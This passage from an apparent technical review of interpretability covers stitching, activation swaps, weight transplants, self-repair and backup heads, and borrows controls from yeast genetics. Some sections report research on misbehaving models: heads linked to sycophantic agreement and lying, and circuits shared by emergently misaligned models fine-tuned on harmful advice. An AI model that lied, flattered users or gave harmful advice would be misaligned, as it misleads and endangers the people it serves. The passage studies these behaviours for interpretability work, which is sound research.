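### Stitching in both directions

A stitch from A to B can work when a stitch from B to A does not. Suppose A's activations encode which digit an image shows, and B's encode only whether the digit is odd or even. A can replace B because a map can convert the digit's identity into odd or even, but B cannot replace A if the host has to name the digit.

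Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this exact. Let $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ be the two sets of activations and $Y$ the correct answer. The conditional information $I(Z_B; Y \mid Z_A)$ measures how much more $Z_B$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows $Z_A$. They call the two functionally similar for the task if

$$I(Z_B; Y \mid Z_A) = I(Z_A; Y \mid Z_B) = 0,$$

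meaning that neither adds anything to the other. They proved that if the host makes the best possible use of its own activations and the stitching layer can be any function, A can be stitched perfectly into B exactly when the first of these terms is zero. A successful stitch in one direction therefore establishes only half of the condition. As a score they suggest dividing the stitched network's accuracy by the host's, doing this in both directions, and taking the lower result.

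In practice a stitching layer can compute only maps of a chosen kind, so the information has to be usable by such a map. Similarity also depends on the task. The activations in the example above are similar for telling odd digits from even ones, but not for identifying the digit. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from image networks and found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. They also found that, in networks trained on 100 kinds of object, almost all pairs of layers were at least as similar for naming one of 20 broader groups as for naming the exact kind.

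Stitching in both directions detects donors that merely contain more information than the host, but it would not have detected the colour network of Smith and colleagues. On the images where shape and colour match, the colour network and the shape network could each replace the other's early layers without loss. If every 7 is on the same colour, the colour reveals everything about the label that the shape does, so by the definition the two networks are equivalent *for that task on those images*. They stop being equivalent when a 7 appears on a different colour. Two-way stitching is therefore a better test than one-way stitching of whether two networks have the same information about the answer, but it does not test whether they obtained it from the same features.

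### Exchanging only part of an activation

Ordinary stitching throws away the host's activation and replaces it entirely. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines stitching with the search for directions described earlier (DAS), so that the host keeps most of its own activation and receives only a part from the donor. If $h_A$ is the host's activation on its input and $h_B$ the donor's activation on another, the new activation is

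$$h = h_A + R_A\left(c\,R_B^{\top} h_B - R_A^{\top} h_A\right).$$

The columns of $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the directions chosen in each network, and $c$ is a scale factor. The method learns both sets of directions together, using swaps from A to B, from B to A, and within each network. Grant reports the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the swap direction that works worst. The swaps within each network favor directions that the network itself uses.

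To compare the method with stitching, Grant trained small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward. The networks read a row of tokens and then had to produce the same number of tokens. Exchanging activations between two such networks required about four dimensions, but a stitching layer worked almost perfectly with two. One reason is that the stitching layer can use parts of the donor's activation that have no effect on the donor's own behaviour. It also needs to find only one working activation for each output, and can ignore the variety in the host's normal activations.

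The new method also found differences that measures such as CKA missed. Recurrent networks keep a running count, while transformers trained on the same task recompute the count at every step. The two had fairly similar internal states by CKA, but swaps between them mostly failed, as expected if the transformer doesn't rely on a stored count.

In another test, some recurrent networks had to reproduce the number of tokens, some to round it to the nearest multiple of three, and others to give the remainder after dividing it by four. Swaps within each network supported the idea that it stores a single number. Swaps between networks with different tasks worked less well. An algorithm with one variable called "number" would therefore describe all of them correctly but leave out a difference between them. The difference may only be one of format, though, because the method allows the map between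 two networks to rotate and rescale, but not to stretch some directions more than others.

Grant also compared versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to be toxic or nontoxic. Toxic versions exchanged activations more successfully with each other than with nontoxic ones. But nontoxic versions did about as well with toxic partners as with each other, so a good score with a nontoxic model would not show that a new model is safe. The method also does not rule out dormant pathways, although using few dimensions should make them less likely.

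### Comparing algorithms without naming them

All these methods test whether one network can use another's signals. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests more directly whether two networks follow the same algorithm, without anyone having to specify the algorithm. Sun and Toneva start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

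Nobody can collect all the networks that implement an algorithm, but one can make variants of a given network by altering components that don't matter for the task. Sun and Toneva make two versions of network A and two of network B. Then they ask whether the two versions of A have activations at least as similar to each other as to those of B, and ask the same about B. If A and B work differently, the answer to both questions should almost always be yes. If they work in the same way, a version of B should be just as close to A as another version of A is, so each answer should be yes about half the time. With $s$ as the average number of yes answers per round, the score is

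$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |s - 1|,$$

which is 0 if both answers are always yes and 1 if there is one yes per round on average.

A similarity of 0.8 between two networks means little unless we know how similar two versions of the same network are.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list first, and two relied on counting. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate, so the outputs alone could hardly distinguish them. Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm. The method could therefore distinguish even closely related algorithms, and congruity was higher between them than between unrelated ones.

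Sun and Toneva then tested indirect object identification, the two-name task from the last section. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes use the same components for it, and that Pythia models share a different set. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But two Pythia models were more congruent with certain GPT-2 models than expected, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

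For these language models, the method relied on earlier studies to identify which components could be safely altered. Using it therefore requires knowing which components matter, though not what they do. If the earlier studies identified the wrong components, some of the variants may no longer implement the original algorithm. The evidence is also indirect, because the method compares activations and doesn't test whether one network can use a part of the other.

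### Moving the weights themselves

A more direct test is to copy a layer's weights from one network into another without a trained map. The transplants described at the start, from an instruction-following model into its base model, had an advantage because the first model began as a copy of the second. A given neuron was therefore likely to have a similar role in both. Networks that start from different random weights don't have their neurons in a shared order.

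Copying a layer from one network to another can change the output even when both networks do the same calculation, because their units may be in a different order. Suppose a host network takes two positive numbers, $x$ and $y$. Its first hidden unit holds $x$, its second holds $y$, and it outputs twice the first plus five times the second. For $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, the output is 11. A donor network does the same calculation, but its first hidden unit holds $y$ and its second holds $x$. If we copy the donor's first layer into the host, the host outputs $2 \times 1 + 5 \times 3 = 17$. If we put the donor's units in the host's order before copying them, the output is 11 again.

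In general, let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the weights before and after a hidden layer, and let $\sigma$ be the function that the network applies to each unit separately. If $P$ is a matrix that only changes the order of the units, then

$$(W_2 P^{\top})\,\sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x),$$

so the reordered network computes exactly the same thing. To prepare a transplant, researchers have to find the $P$ that lines up the donor's units with the host's. A layer from the middle of a network needs two such matrices, because the order of its inputs may differ as well as the order of its outputs. Trying every order is hopeless even for small layers, since ten units already have 3,628,800 possible orders. A practical alternative is to run both networks on the same inputs and pair the units that respond most alike.

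Reordering helps the donor much less than an ordinary stitching layer does. It cannot combine features, discard them or move a cluster, so it could not have turned a 7 into an 8 unless the donor already had interchangeable units for the two. Bansal and colleagues point out that researchers can also limit a stitching layer to reordering, which amounts to the same test for a donor's early layers.

Many networks that can be stitched would probably fail a test that only allowed units to be reordered. In Almudévar and Ortega's comparisons, a map that could only rotate activations always reproduced the other layer less accurately than one that could also change their overall scale, and a fully flexible linear map did best. Reordering is a very restricted kind of rotation, so it can't do better than the best rotation.

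But a failed transplant would not show that the networks work differently. The network that rotated its two inputs by 20 degrees kept them separate along tilted axes, so no reordering would match its units to those of a network that keeps one input in each unit. A transplanted layer might also produce a signal too large or too small for the host. If a transplant did work after only reordering, it would be much stronger evidence that the donor's layer can do the host's job than a successful stitch would be, because the layer would have done the job with its own weights.

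## How do signal size, context and backup components distort swaps in networks?

A part that carries the right information can fail in a host because its signal is too weak, or because the host needs something slightly different from it on that input. An unsuitable part can also pass the test because its signal is unusually strong, or because another component performs its function. Geneticists call these problems dosage, context and redundancy. All three occur in neural networks, though each differs in some way from its genetic counterpart.

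### Signals of the wrong size

Interpretability researchers usually take an activation's direction to show what the signal means and its length, or norm, to show how strong it is. Suppose a later unit fires if it receives at least 2 along a certain direction, and the host's own part sends 3. A donor part that sends 1 in exactly the right direction fails, though it would succeed if we tripled its output. Another donor's signal is 80 degrees off, so only about 17% of its length counts. At a length of 3 it contributes about 0.5 and fails, but at a length of 15 it contributes 2.6 and the unit fires. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* mentions real patching experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

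Signal size can explain much of a measured effect. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) is about attention heads that language models seem to use both when they agree with a user's mistake and when they lie. The experimenters switched these heads off and measured the change in the difference between two answers' logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens). In Mistral-7B the difference moved by 0.45, compared with 0.01 for randomly chosen heads. But random heads with equally large output weights moved it by 0.31, so size may account for much of the effect. In Gemma-2-2B the corresponding figures were 3.91, 0.22 and 0.61, so size explains little of the effect there.

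### What normalisation changes

The length of a swapped signal usually matters, even though layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before a transformer layer processes it.

Suppose the rest of the stream is (4, 0) and a head adds (0, 3). The sum is (4, 3), which has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.80, 0.60). If we double the head's output, the sum is (4, 6), which rescales to about (0.55, 0.83). The head now contributes more and the rest of the stream contributes less, although we changed only the head. If we instead double the whole stream to (8, 6), the next layer still receives (0.80, 0.60). But the stream is twice as long, so whatever that layer adds to it will count for half as much.

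A signal's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the stream's vectors get longer from layer to layer. A signal strong enough in an early layer could therefore be too weak if an experimenter inserts it unchanged into a late one.

Normalisation absorbs some errors in a signal's length. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared changes to only an activation's direction with changes to only its length, each moving the activation by a distance of 5. By the final layer, both had grown, the changes in direction to about 124 and the changes in length to about 39. A small error in a donor signal's direction may therefore disturb the host more than an error of the same size in its length.

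### Weak signals in merged networks

Researchers sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, after putting their units in the same order. Merging shows how signal size alone can make compatible parts look incompatible, although it is not a swap. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) found that activations in merged networks varied less and less from input to input in deeper layers. In a merged network with 35 layers, the last units gave almost the same output whatever the input was.

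The cause is simple statistics. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the values of two matched units, with the same variance $V$ and a correlation of $\rho$. Their average has the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{X_1 + X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,V.$$

Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but if every layer lost 30%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers.

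REPAIR rescales and shifts each unit so that its average and spread match those of the original networks, without adding new features. It reduced the accuracy lost by merging from 76 percentage points to 20 for two networks trained on ImageNet, and from 16 to 1.5 for two smaller networks trained on small photographs. Without the rescaling, the features these networks had learned would have seemed incompatible. The human β-tubulin genes that worked only at the yeast gene's own locus are a similar case.

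Language models have the same problem. *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher–Rao Manifold* (2026) reports that simple averaging reduces the variance of activations in their middle and late layers, and that a method that preserves the variance gives better merged models. Merging can also fail for other reasons. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) found combinations of tasks for which every merging method failed badly. These failures correlated with differences in how the models represented the tasks, and hardly at all with conflicts between their weights, so rescaling would probably not repair them.

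### Zero is not always "nothing"

The comparison with gene dosage fails at zero, because setting an activation to zero may still send a strong signal to later layers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show this with models that judge whether a statement is true. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on a false statement that differs only in the claim it makes. The value 4, halfway between them, favours neither verdict. Ahmad and colleagues measure what an intervention does on a scale where the neuron's own value is 1, the halfway value is 0 and the other statement's value is −1. If $m$ is the halfway value and $\Delta$ is the other statement's value minus the neuron's own, then setting the neuron to $v$ gives a dose of

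$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

Setting this neuron to zero on the true statement gives $\lambda = 2 \times 4 / (-2) = -4$. This sends a signal for "false" four times as strong as the false statement's own, although the experimenter meant to remove the signal, as a null allele would. Replacing the activation with its average over many statements gives a dose near zero on average, but not for every pair of statements.

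### The same head on different prompts

A component may do different things on different prompts, so a swap that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched separately on each prompt for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, and the results fell into two groups according to the sentence template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also found families of circuits for indirect object identification, the two-name task. One head worked in almost the same way whichever name came first. In other cases, the same component did its job differently depending on the prompt, which a list of the components involved would not show.

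Larger models can be more consistent. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had two models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, rate sentences under original and reworded instructions. In one task, the circuits for the two wordings shared about 75% of their connections. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared only 65–70%, so rewording made no more difference than a new sample of examples. Two circuits can therefore differ by about a third of their connections on the same task.

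Comparing lists of connections is an indirect test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a more direct one, in which the experimenters took the activations of an agreement circuit from one sentence template and inserted them into another. Most of these swaps worked about as well as swaps within a template. The simplest template was an exception, because it accepted activations from the others but its own did not work in them. On most altered versions of the main template, the circuit's activations had 81–88% of the effect needed to control the verb, compared with 83% on the original, but the result did not hold when an adverb came before the verb. **A circuit can therefore generalise well and still fail after a change that seems trivial to us.**

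A yeast gene can also matter in one medium and not in another, but a geneticist can keep the medium the same throughout an experiment. A network's internal state changes with every token, so it is much harder to know whether two prompts put a component in the same conditions.

### Layers that grew up together

Training adjusts all the layers of a network at once, so later layers come to depend on what earlier ones do. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence by comparing the directions of what different layers add to the stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4, so each layer partly undid what the one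 before it had added. Layers further apart did not do this.

The pattern emerged during training. In OLMo 7B, for example, it was absent after 5% of training but had begun to appear after 21%. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's output. The more they increased it, up to double, the more the next layer opposed it. When they removed it, the next layer's output could even begin to point in the direction of the missing output. They suggest that one layer outputs several possible features and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this explanation.

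If we put another network's layer into such a host, the host's next layer will still make the corrections that suited the original layer. It could remove something useful from the donor layer's output, or leave in something that the original layer would never have produced. The swap might therefore fail even if both layers compute the same useful features. Replacing the neighbours as well helped human C3 in yeast, but it may not be enough here, because every later layer of a transformer reads the inserted layer's output, whereas a protein touches only a few partners.

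The corrections become less effective once the earlier layer's output is more than twice its normal strength. Patrawala and colleagues think this may be why steering a model's behaviour sometimes requires raising a feature to ten times its highest normal value. Similarly, an oversized donor signal might persist despite a correction that would have removed a signal of normal size.

### Activations that no input produces

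Even a swap within one network can create an activation that the network never has in normal use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues give a geometric reason. Suppose the natural activations for one kind of input fill a disc with a radius of 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. They proved that, with enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates being swapped.

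They also found such departures in practice with three common methods, including DAS, even where the swaps had the predicted effects. A departure is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the later layers, but harmful if it activates a dormant pathway or has an effect that appears only in some contexts. In one of their small networks, a swap produces the intended answer while a separate signal representing the context is below 0.75. Above that, the network switches to a third answer, which it gives without the swap only when the context signal is at least 1. Tests run only with the context signal below 0.75 would miss this problem.

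Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training the swap with a penalty for the distance between swapped activations and the average of natural activations that already have the intended values. On artificial data, this cut the measured departure from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions also worked better on kinds of input left out of training. But they warn that smaller departures do not rule out an active hidden pathway.

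A foreign gene can also put a cell into an unnatural state, but hidden damage may show as the cell lives and divides. A patched run of a language model often ends after a single token, so similar damage has less chance to show.

### How an inert part can pass

Suppose components A and B each send 1 to a unit that fires if it receives 1 or more in total. We replace A with an inert part that always sends 0:

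| | B present | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A in place | receives 2, fires | receives 1, fires |
| Inert part in place of A | receives 1, fires | receives 0, does not fire |

As long as B is present, the inert part can replace A, even though only A sends a signal. The inert part could also replace B while A is present, so an experimenter who replaced them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. A and B are like a pair of paralogs where a cell survives losing either gene but dies if it loses both. If the unit needed a signal of 2 to fire, the inert part would fail the test even with B present, so the result depends on how much signal the host supplies beyond what the unit needs.

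The backup can also be inactive until A stops working. Suppose B sends 1 minus whatever A sends. While A sends 1, B sends 0 and looks inert. If we replace A with the inert part, B sends 1 and the unit still fires. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that if we examine components one at a time in an undamaged network, such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component, both in its activation and in the effect of removing it.

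### Backup heads in language models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) reported the first clear case of backup components, in GPT-2 small. The paper explains how the model does indirect object identification. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, now known as backup name movers, took over. Only four of these had closely resembled name movers beforehand.

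The circuit described in "Interpretability in the Wild" reproduced 87% of the full model's normal preference for the right name. But a search for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently found some that made the two differ by almost as much as that whole preference. So an account that is accurate for an undamaged network can still be badly wrong about what happens after a part is replaced.

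Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. When they disrupted one attention layer during factual recall, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally reduced the score of the most likely answer, reduced it less after the disruption.

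When other components compensate for a removed one, the effect is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing an attention head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit with how far that logit falls when the head is removed. If the head contributes 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary training text, not just on special tasks. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

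Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from backup components. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers, though they treat the figure as rough.

Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally work against the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the two-name task to two heads of this kind, and they find that the backup name movers work differently.

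When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. The backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance when the researchers held normalisation fixed, so rescaling does not explain most of it. The increase was also not a general response to damage, because removing other sets of three heads with similar overall effects did not reveal the same backups.

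### Repair in larger models

If larger models repaired themselves more, swap tests on them would be even harder to interpret. The evidence so far points the other way, at least for this task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, disabled heads that fetch the right name in six Pythia models. They chose the heads so that each model lost a similar direct contribution. Then they repeated the experiment while holding the backup heads, or both the backups and the heads that suppress the answer, at their normal outputs. The table shows three of the models, in logits:

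| Model size | Contribution removed | Actual loss | Loss with backups held | Loss with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model lost nothing and favored the right name slightly more than before. Most of its repair came from the suppressors, which had less to suppress. In the largest model, about two thirds of the damage reached the output. Its backups still helped, since holding them fixed raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88, but their response was spread over many more heads. Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to account for 90% of the helpful response at 12 billion parameters, compared with one head at 1 billion. Some losses exceeded the contribution removed, which suggests that holding heads fixed also disturbs later layers.

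The same repair can hide a part that works badly. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. An equally poor replacement could therefore pass in a small model and fail in a larger one. These results come from one type of prompt, however, and other abilities may not follow the same trend.

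### Active compensation or passive redundancy?

A language model could show active compensation, in which a backup responds to the loss of another component, even though its weights stay the same throughout a run. Yeast that makes more *TDH2* messenger RNA after losing *TDH3* does so without changing its *TDH2* gene. If genes correspond to weights and gene products to activations, active compensation depends on whether the backup's output changes and whether the network needs that change.

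Removing the main part while holding the backup at its normal level is hard in yeast but easy in a network. When Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57 logits. The backup heads' normal activity was not enough, so by this standard they compensate actively. The two components in the table with the inert part are passively redundant, because B sends 1 whether or not A is there.

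Ahmad and colleagues call self-repair passive because they think it reveals a connection that was already at work before the damage. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they gradually changed one or two neurons that carry much of the true-or-false verdict and measured 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded, almost linearly. Lines fitted to three doses of this change predicted the response at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. If a component had switched on only after a serious loss, its response would have stayed flat at first and then risen. Most of the 68 (52) opposed the neurons' signal, as did all seven heads that followed the pattern in GPT-2 small's two-name task. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, perhaps because reversing a signal does not shorten the stream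 as removing it does.

The straight lines are good evidence that nothing new switches on, but they do not show whether a component can supply the answer itself. Suppose A normally sends 1, a backup sends 1 − A, and an opponent sends −0.7 × A. The backup and the opponent both send more when A sends less, and both responses are straight lines. When A is removed, the backup goes from 0 to 1, which replaces the missing signal. The opponent goes from −0.7 to 0 because it has stopped cancelling A's signal, so its response gives no reason to think that it shares a function with A.

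Rushing and Nanda suggest that real backups might arise because several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. On other kinds of text, the backup name movers copy names even when the model is undamaged. In the two-name task, they begin to copy names if they receive the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Other heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to have backups, so the explanation may apply only to some jobs.

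The comparison with cells is also limited here because a cell can respond to a loss by adjusting both earlier and later steps of a pathway. While a transformer processes a token, only the layers after the damage can respond, so a backup in an earlier layer can help only if it was already active.

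## Which controls separate shared function from mere compatibility?

A swap may succeed because the new part does the old part's job, because a backup does that job, because the host would have worked with almost any part, or because the procedure itself changed the result. Geneticists face similar problems when they compare alleles from different strains, and their reciprocal hemizygosity test is a good model for swaps in networks.

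### Two hybrids that differ in one gene

Suppose one yeast strain grows on glycerol, another does not, and geneticists suspect that the gene *GUT1* is responsible. Comparing the strains directly can't settle this, because they also differ in many other genes. The reciprocal hemizygosity test gets around the problem in four steps:

1. Delete *GUT1* in a sample of each strain, and keep both original strains.
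2. Cross the first strain's deletion version with the original second strain. The hybrid has only the second strain's *GUT1* allele.
3. Cross the original first strain with the second strain's deletion version. This hybrid has only the first strain's allele.
4. Measure how well both hybrids grow on glycerol.

*Re-evaluation of glycerol utilization in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* compares two hybrids of a strain that grows on glycerol and one that does not. Earlier crosses had pointed to the stretch of chromosome around *GUT1*, but the cause could have been a neighbouring gene. Each hybrid was hemizygous for *GUT1*, meaning it had one copy of the gene instead of the usual two. Both inherited a set of chromosomes from each strain, so they should be identical except for the *GUT1* allele they kept. The hybrid with only the glycerol-growing strain's allele grew on glycerol, and the hybrid with only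 the other allele did not.

The hybrid is the host $H$ in the notation used at the start, and geneticists compare $H[p]$ with $H[q]$, with everything else the same. If both hybrids had grown equally well, the alleles would have been interchangeable in this host, on this measure. But that would mean little unless a hybrid with neither allele failed to grow.

Stern (2014), in *Identification of loci that cause phenotypic variation in diverse species*, prefers this test to inserting a gene from one strain or species into another, because an inserted gene may behave abnormally in its new location or disrupt nearby genes. In the reciprocal test, both alleles stay in their normal locations. Each hybrid has one working copy, so the number of copies cannot explain a difference between the hybrids, and the test also works for essential genes.

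Comparing the hybrids can still give the wrong answer. A deletion may remove DNA that regulates a neighbouring gene, so the hybrids differ for a reason unrelated to the two alleles. In flies, interactions between paired chromosomes, known as transvection, can instead make the two alleles look more alike.

### A screen with many false positives

A simpler test uses only one of the two hybrids. Kim, Huh and colleagues (2012), in *A Noncomplementation Screen for Quantitative Trait Alleles in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, crossed nine diverse yeast strains with a library of laboratory strains, each missing one of nearly 4,700 genes. Each hybrid's only copy of that gene came from the diverse strain. If the hybrid's colonies had an unusual colour or size, the diverse strain's allele might be faulty.

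However, the colonies might also look unusual because one copy of the gene is not enough, whichever allele is present. To check for this, Kim and colleagues crossed the library with ordinary laboratory yeast and discarded genes that had an effect there too. This check misses cases where one copy is enough in laboratory yeast but not in the hybrid, which is called background-dependent haploinsufficiency. The reciprocal test detects these cases because each hybrid has only one copy in the same mixed background, so both should look equally unusual.

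| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Unusual colonies in at least one cross | 595 genes |
| No such effect in crosses between laboratory strains | 366 genes |
| Losing both copies also changes colour or size | 36 genes |
| Same effect in newly made hybrids | 25 genes |
| Deletions available in both parents | 18 genes (44 alleles) |
| Reciprocal hybrids differ | 10 genes (14 alleles) |

Of the eight genes that failed at the last stage, one showed haploinsufficiency. Three others had become candidates because of second-site mutations, which are accidental mutations elsewhere in a deletion strain's genome. The filters may also have removed some real effects, because Kim and colleagues ran the reciprocal test only on genes that had passed every earlier stage.

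Even the 14 remaining alleles were doubtful. Two of them were identical to the laboratory allele in and near the gene, so the alleles could hardly explain the result. Kim and colleagues suspected more second-site mutations. They made new deletion strains, crossed them back to their parents to remove such mutations, and repeated the test on 11 alleles, including one from a pilot experiment. Only five showed a difference. For three of these, the result depended on which parent had which mating type, and for a fourth, the effect had reversed. The pilot allele, a version of *CTT1* that makes yeast sensitive to hydrogen peroxide, was the only one that clearly gave the same result as before. Its effect was also large, about the same as that of deleting the gene.

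Making several hybrids independently reduces the risk that one stray mutation explains the result. *Barcoded reciprocal hemizygosity analysis via sequencing illuminates the complex genetic basis* describes a much larger version of the test, which excluded any gene with fewer than three separate hybrids for each allele. But Kim and colleagues point out that selection may favour second-site mutations that compensate for a deletion, so separately made strains could all be biased in the same direction.

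### Seven controls for networks

Copying a head's weights does not introduce accidental mutations, but training a network after a swap can change other parts or teach a stitching layer to do the work. Networks also make it easy to delete several parts at once, or to change the size of a signal. A good swap test for networks could include seven controls:

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Put the host's own part back using the same procedure | The procedure itself harms or helps the host |
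| Insert a random or untrained part | The host accepts almost anything |
| Swap in both directions | Only one part can replace the other |
| Vary the signal size | A suitable part is too weak, or an unsuitable one works by force |
| Remove known backups first | Another part does the job |
| Test on new inputs | The swap works only on the inputs used to find it |
| Score several behaviours | The main measure misses damage |

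The first control also provides a scale. If $m$ is the measure, the donor's recovery is

$$R = \frac{m(H[\text{donor}]) - m(H[\text{empty}])}{m(H[\text{own}]) - m(H[\text{empty}])},$$

where "own" means the host's own part after the same swap procedure. A donor that is no better than an empty slot scores 0, and one that works as well as the host's own part scores 1.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used a score of this kind. They trained three versions of a language model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. All three also gave harmful answers on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They listed the five attention heads that seemed to contribute most to this effect in each version, and three heads were on all three lists.

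They then ran two versions on the same text and replaced the three heads' outputs in one, the host, with those from the other. They measured how strongly the host preferred a harmful answer to a harmless one. Instead of an empty slot, they used the heads' outputs from the model before the harmful training. Putting the host's own outputs back changed nothing, as expected. Average recovery for the six swaps between versions ranged from 0.59 to 1.19.

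Recovery was 1.10 when the finance heads were put into the medical model, but only 0.59 when the medical heads were put into the finance model. With just nine test prompts, these figures are uncertain (95% intervals 0.74 to 1.47 and 0.42 to 0.81). The medical heads were also the weaker donor in the sports model, so the difference may only reflect a smaller signal. Haseeb and Tahir did not scale up that signal to check. They had also trained a version on harmless medical advice, which would have been a useful donor. If its heads had also restored the preference for harmful answers, the swaps would have been much weaker evidence that the harmful versions share something.

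Haseeb and Tahir partly guarded against overfitting by choosing the heads using 50 prompts and testing them on others. When they replaced the outputs of all five listed heads with those from before the harmful training, the finance model's harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, its answers stayed coherent, and its score on 30 mathematics questions hardly changed. But they scored the swaps *between* versions only on the preference for fixed answers, so the evidence for interchangeability comes from one behaviour.

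### How good is a random part?

Random controls matter because some methods give impressive results on networks that have learned nothing. For example, the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on random language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested probes trained to predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

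The paper suggests a simple calculation. If researchers run the same analysis on $B$ random networks, and $k$ of these score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The same calculation works for random sets of heads. In each of their three models, Haseeb and Tahir compared the five chosen heads with ten random sets from the same layers, and the chosen heads reduced harmful answers more than any of the ten. For a single model, this is weak evidence, with a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, but the same result in all three models is less likely to be luck.

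A fully random network, used as a control, shows how much the method can find without any training, while resetting only one block of layers shows whether the result depends on what that block learned. In a swap test, the random part should also send a signal of normal size. Quirke trained a small transformer to add and subtract, then inserted the signal for one operation while the network processed a prompt for the other. At the highest strength, the network gave the inserted operation's answer 94% of the time, compared with 4% without the insertion. The most effective random signal of the same size reached 33%, so about a third of the 94% success rate required no information about the operation.

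### Direction, strength and backups

Copying one layer over another can cause much more disruption in one direction than in the other, even when the layers are neighbours. When Garcia copied layers of Qwen3-8B over their neighbours, the worse direction typically caused about 1.5 times as much disruption as the better one, and for a tenth of the pairs the ratio was above 2.6. Garcia therefore scored each pair by its worse direction.

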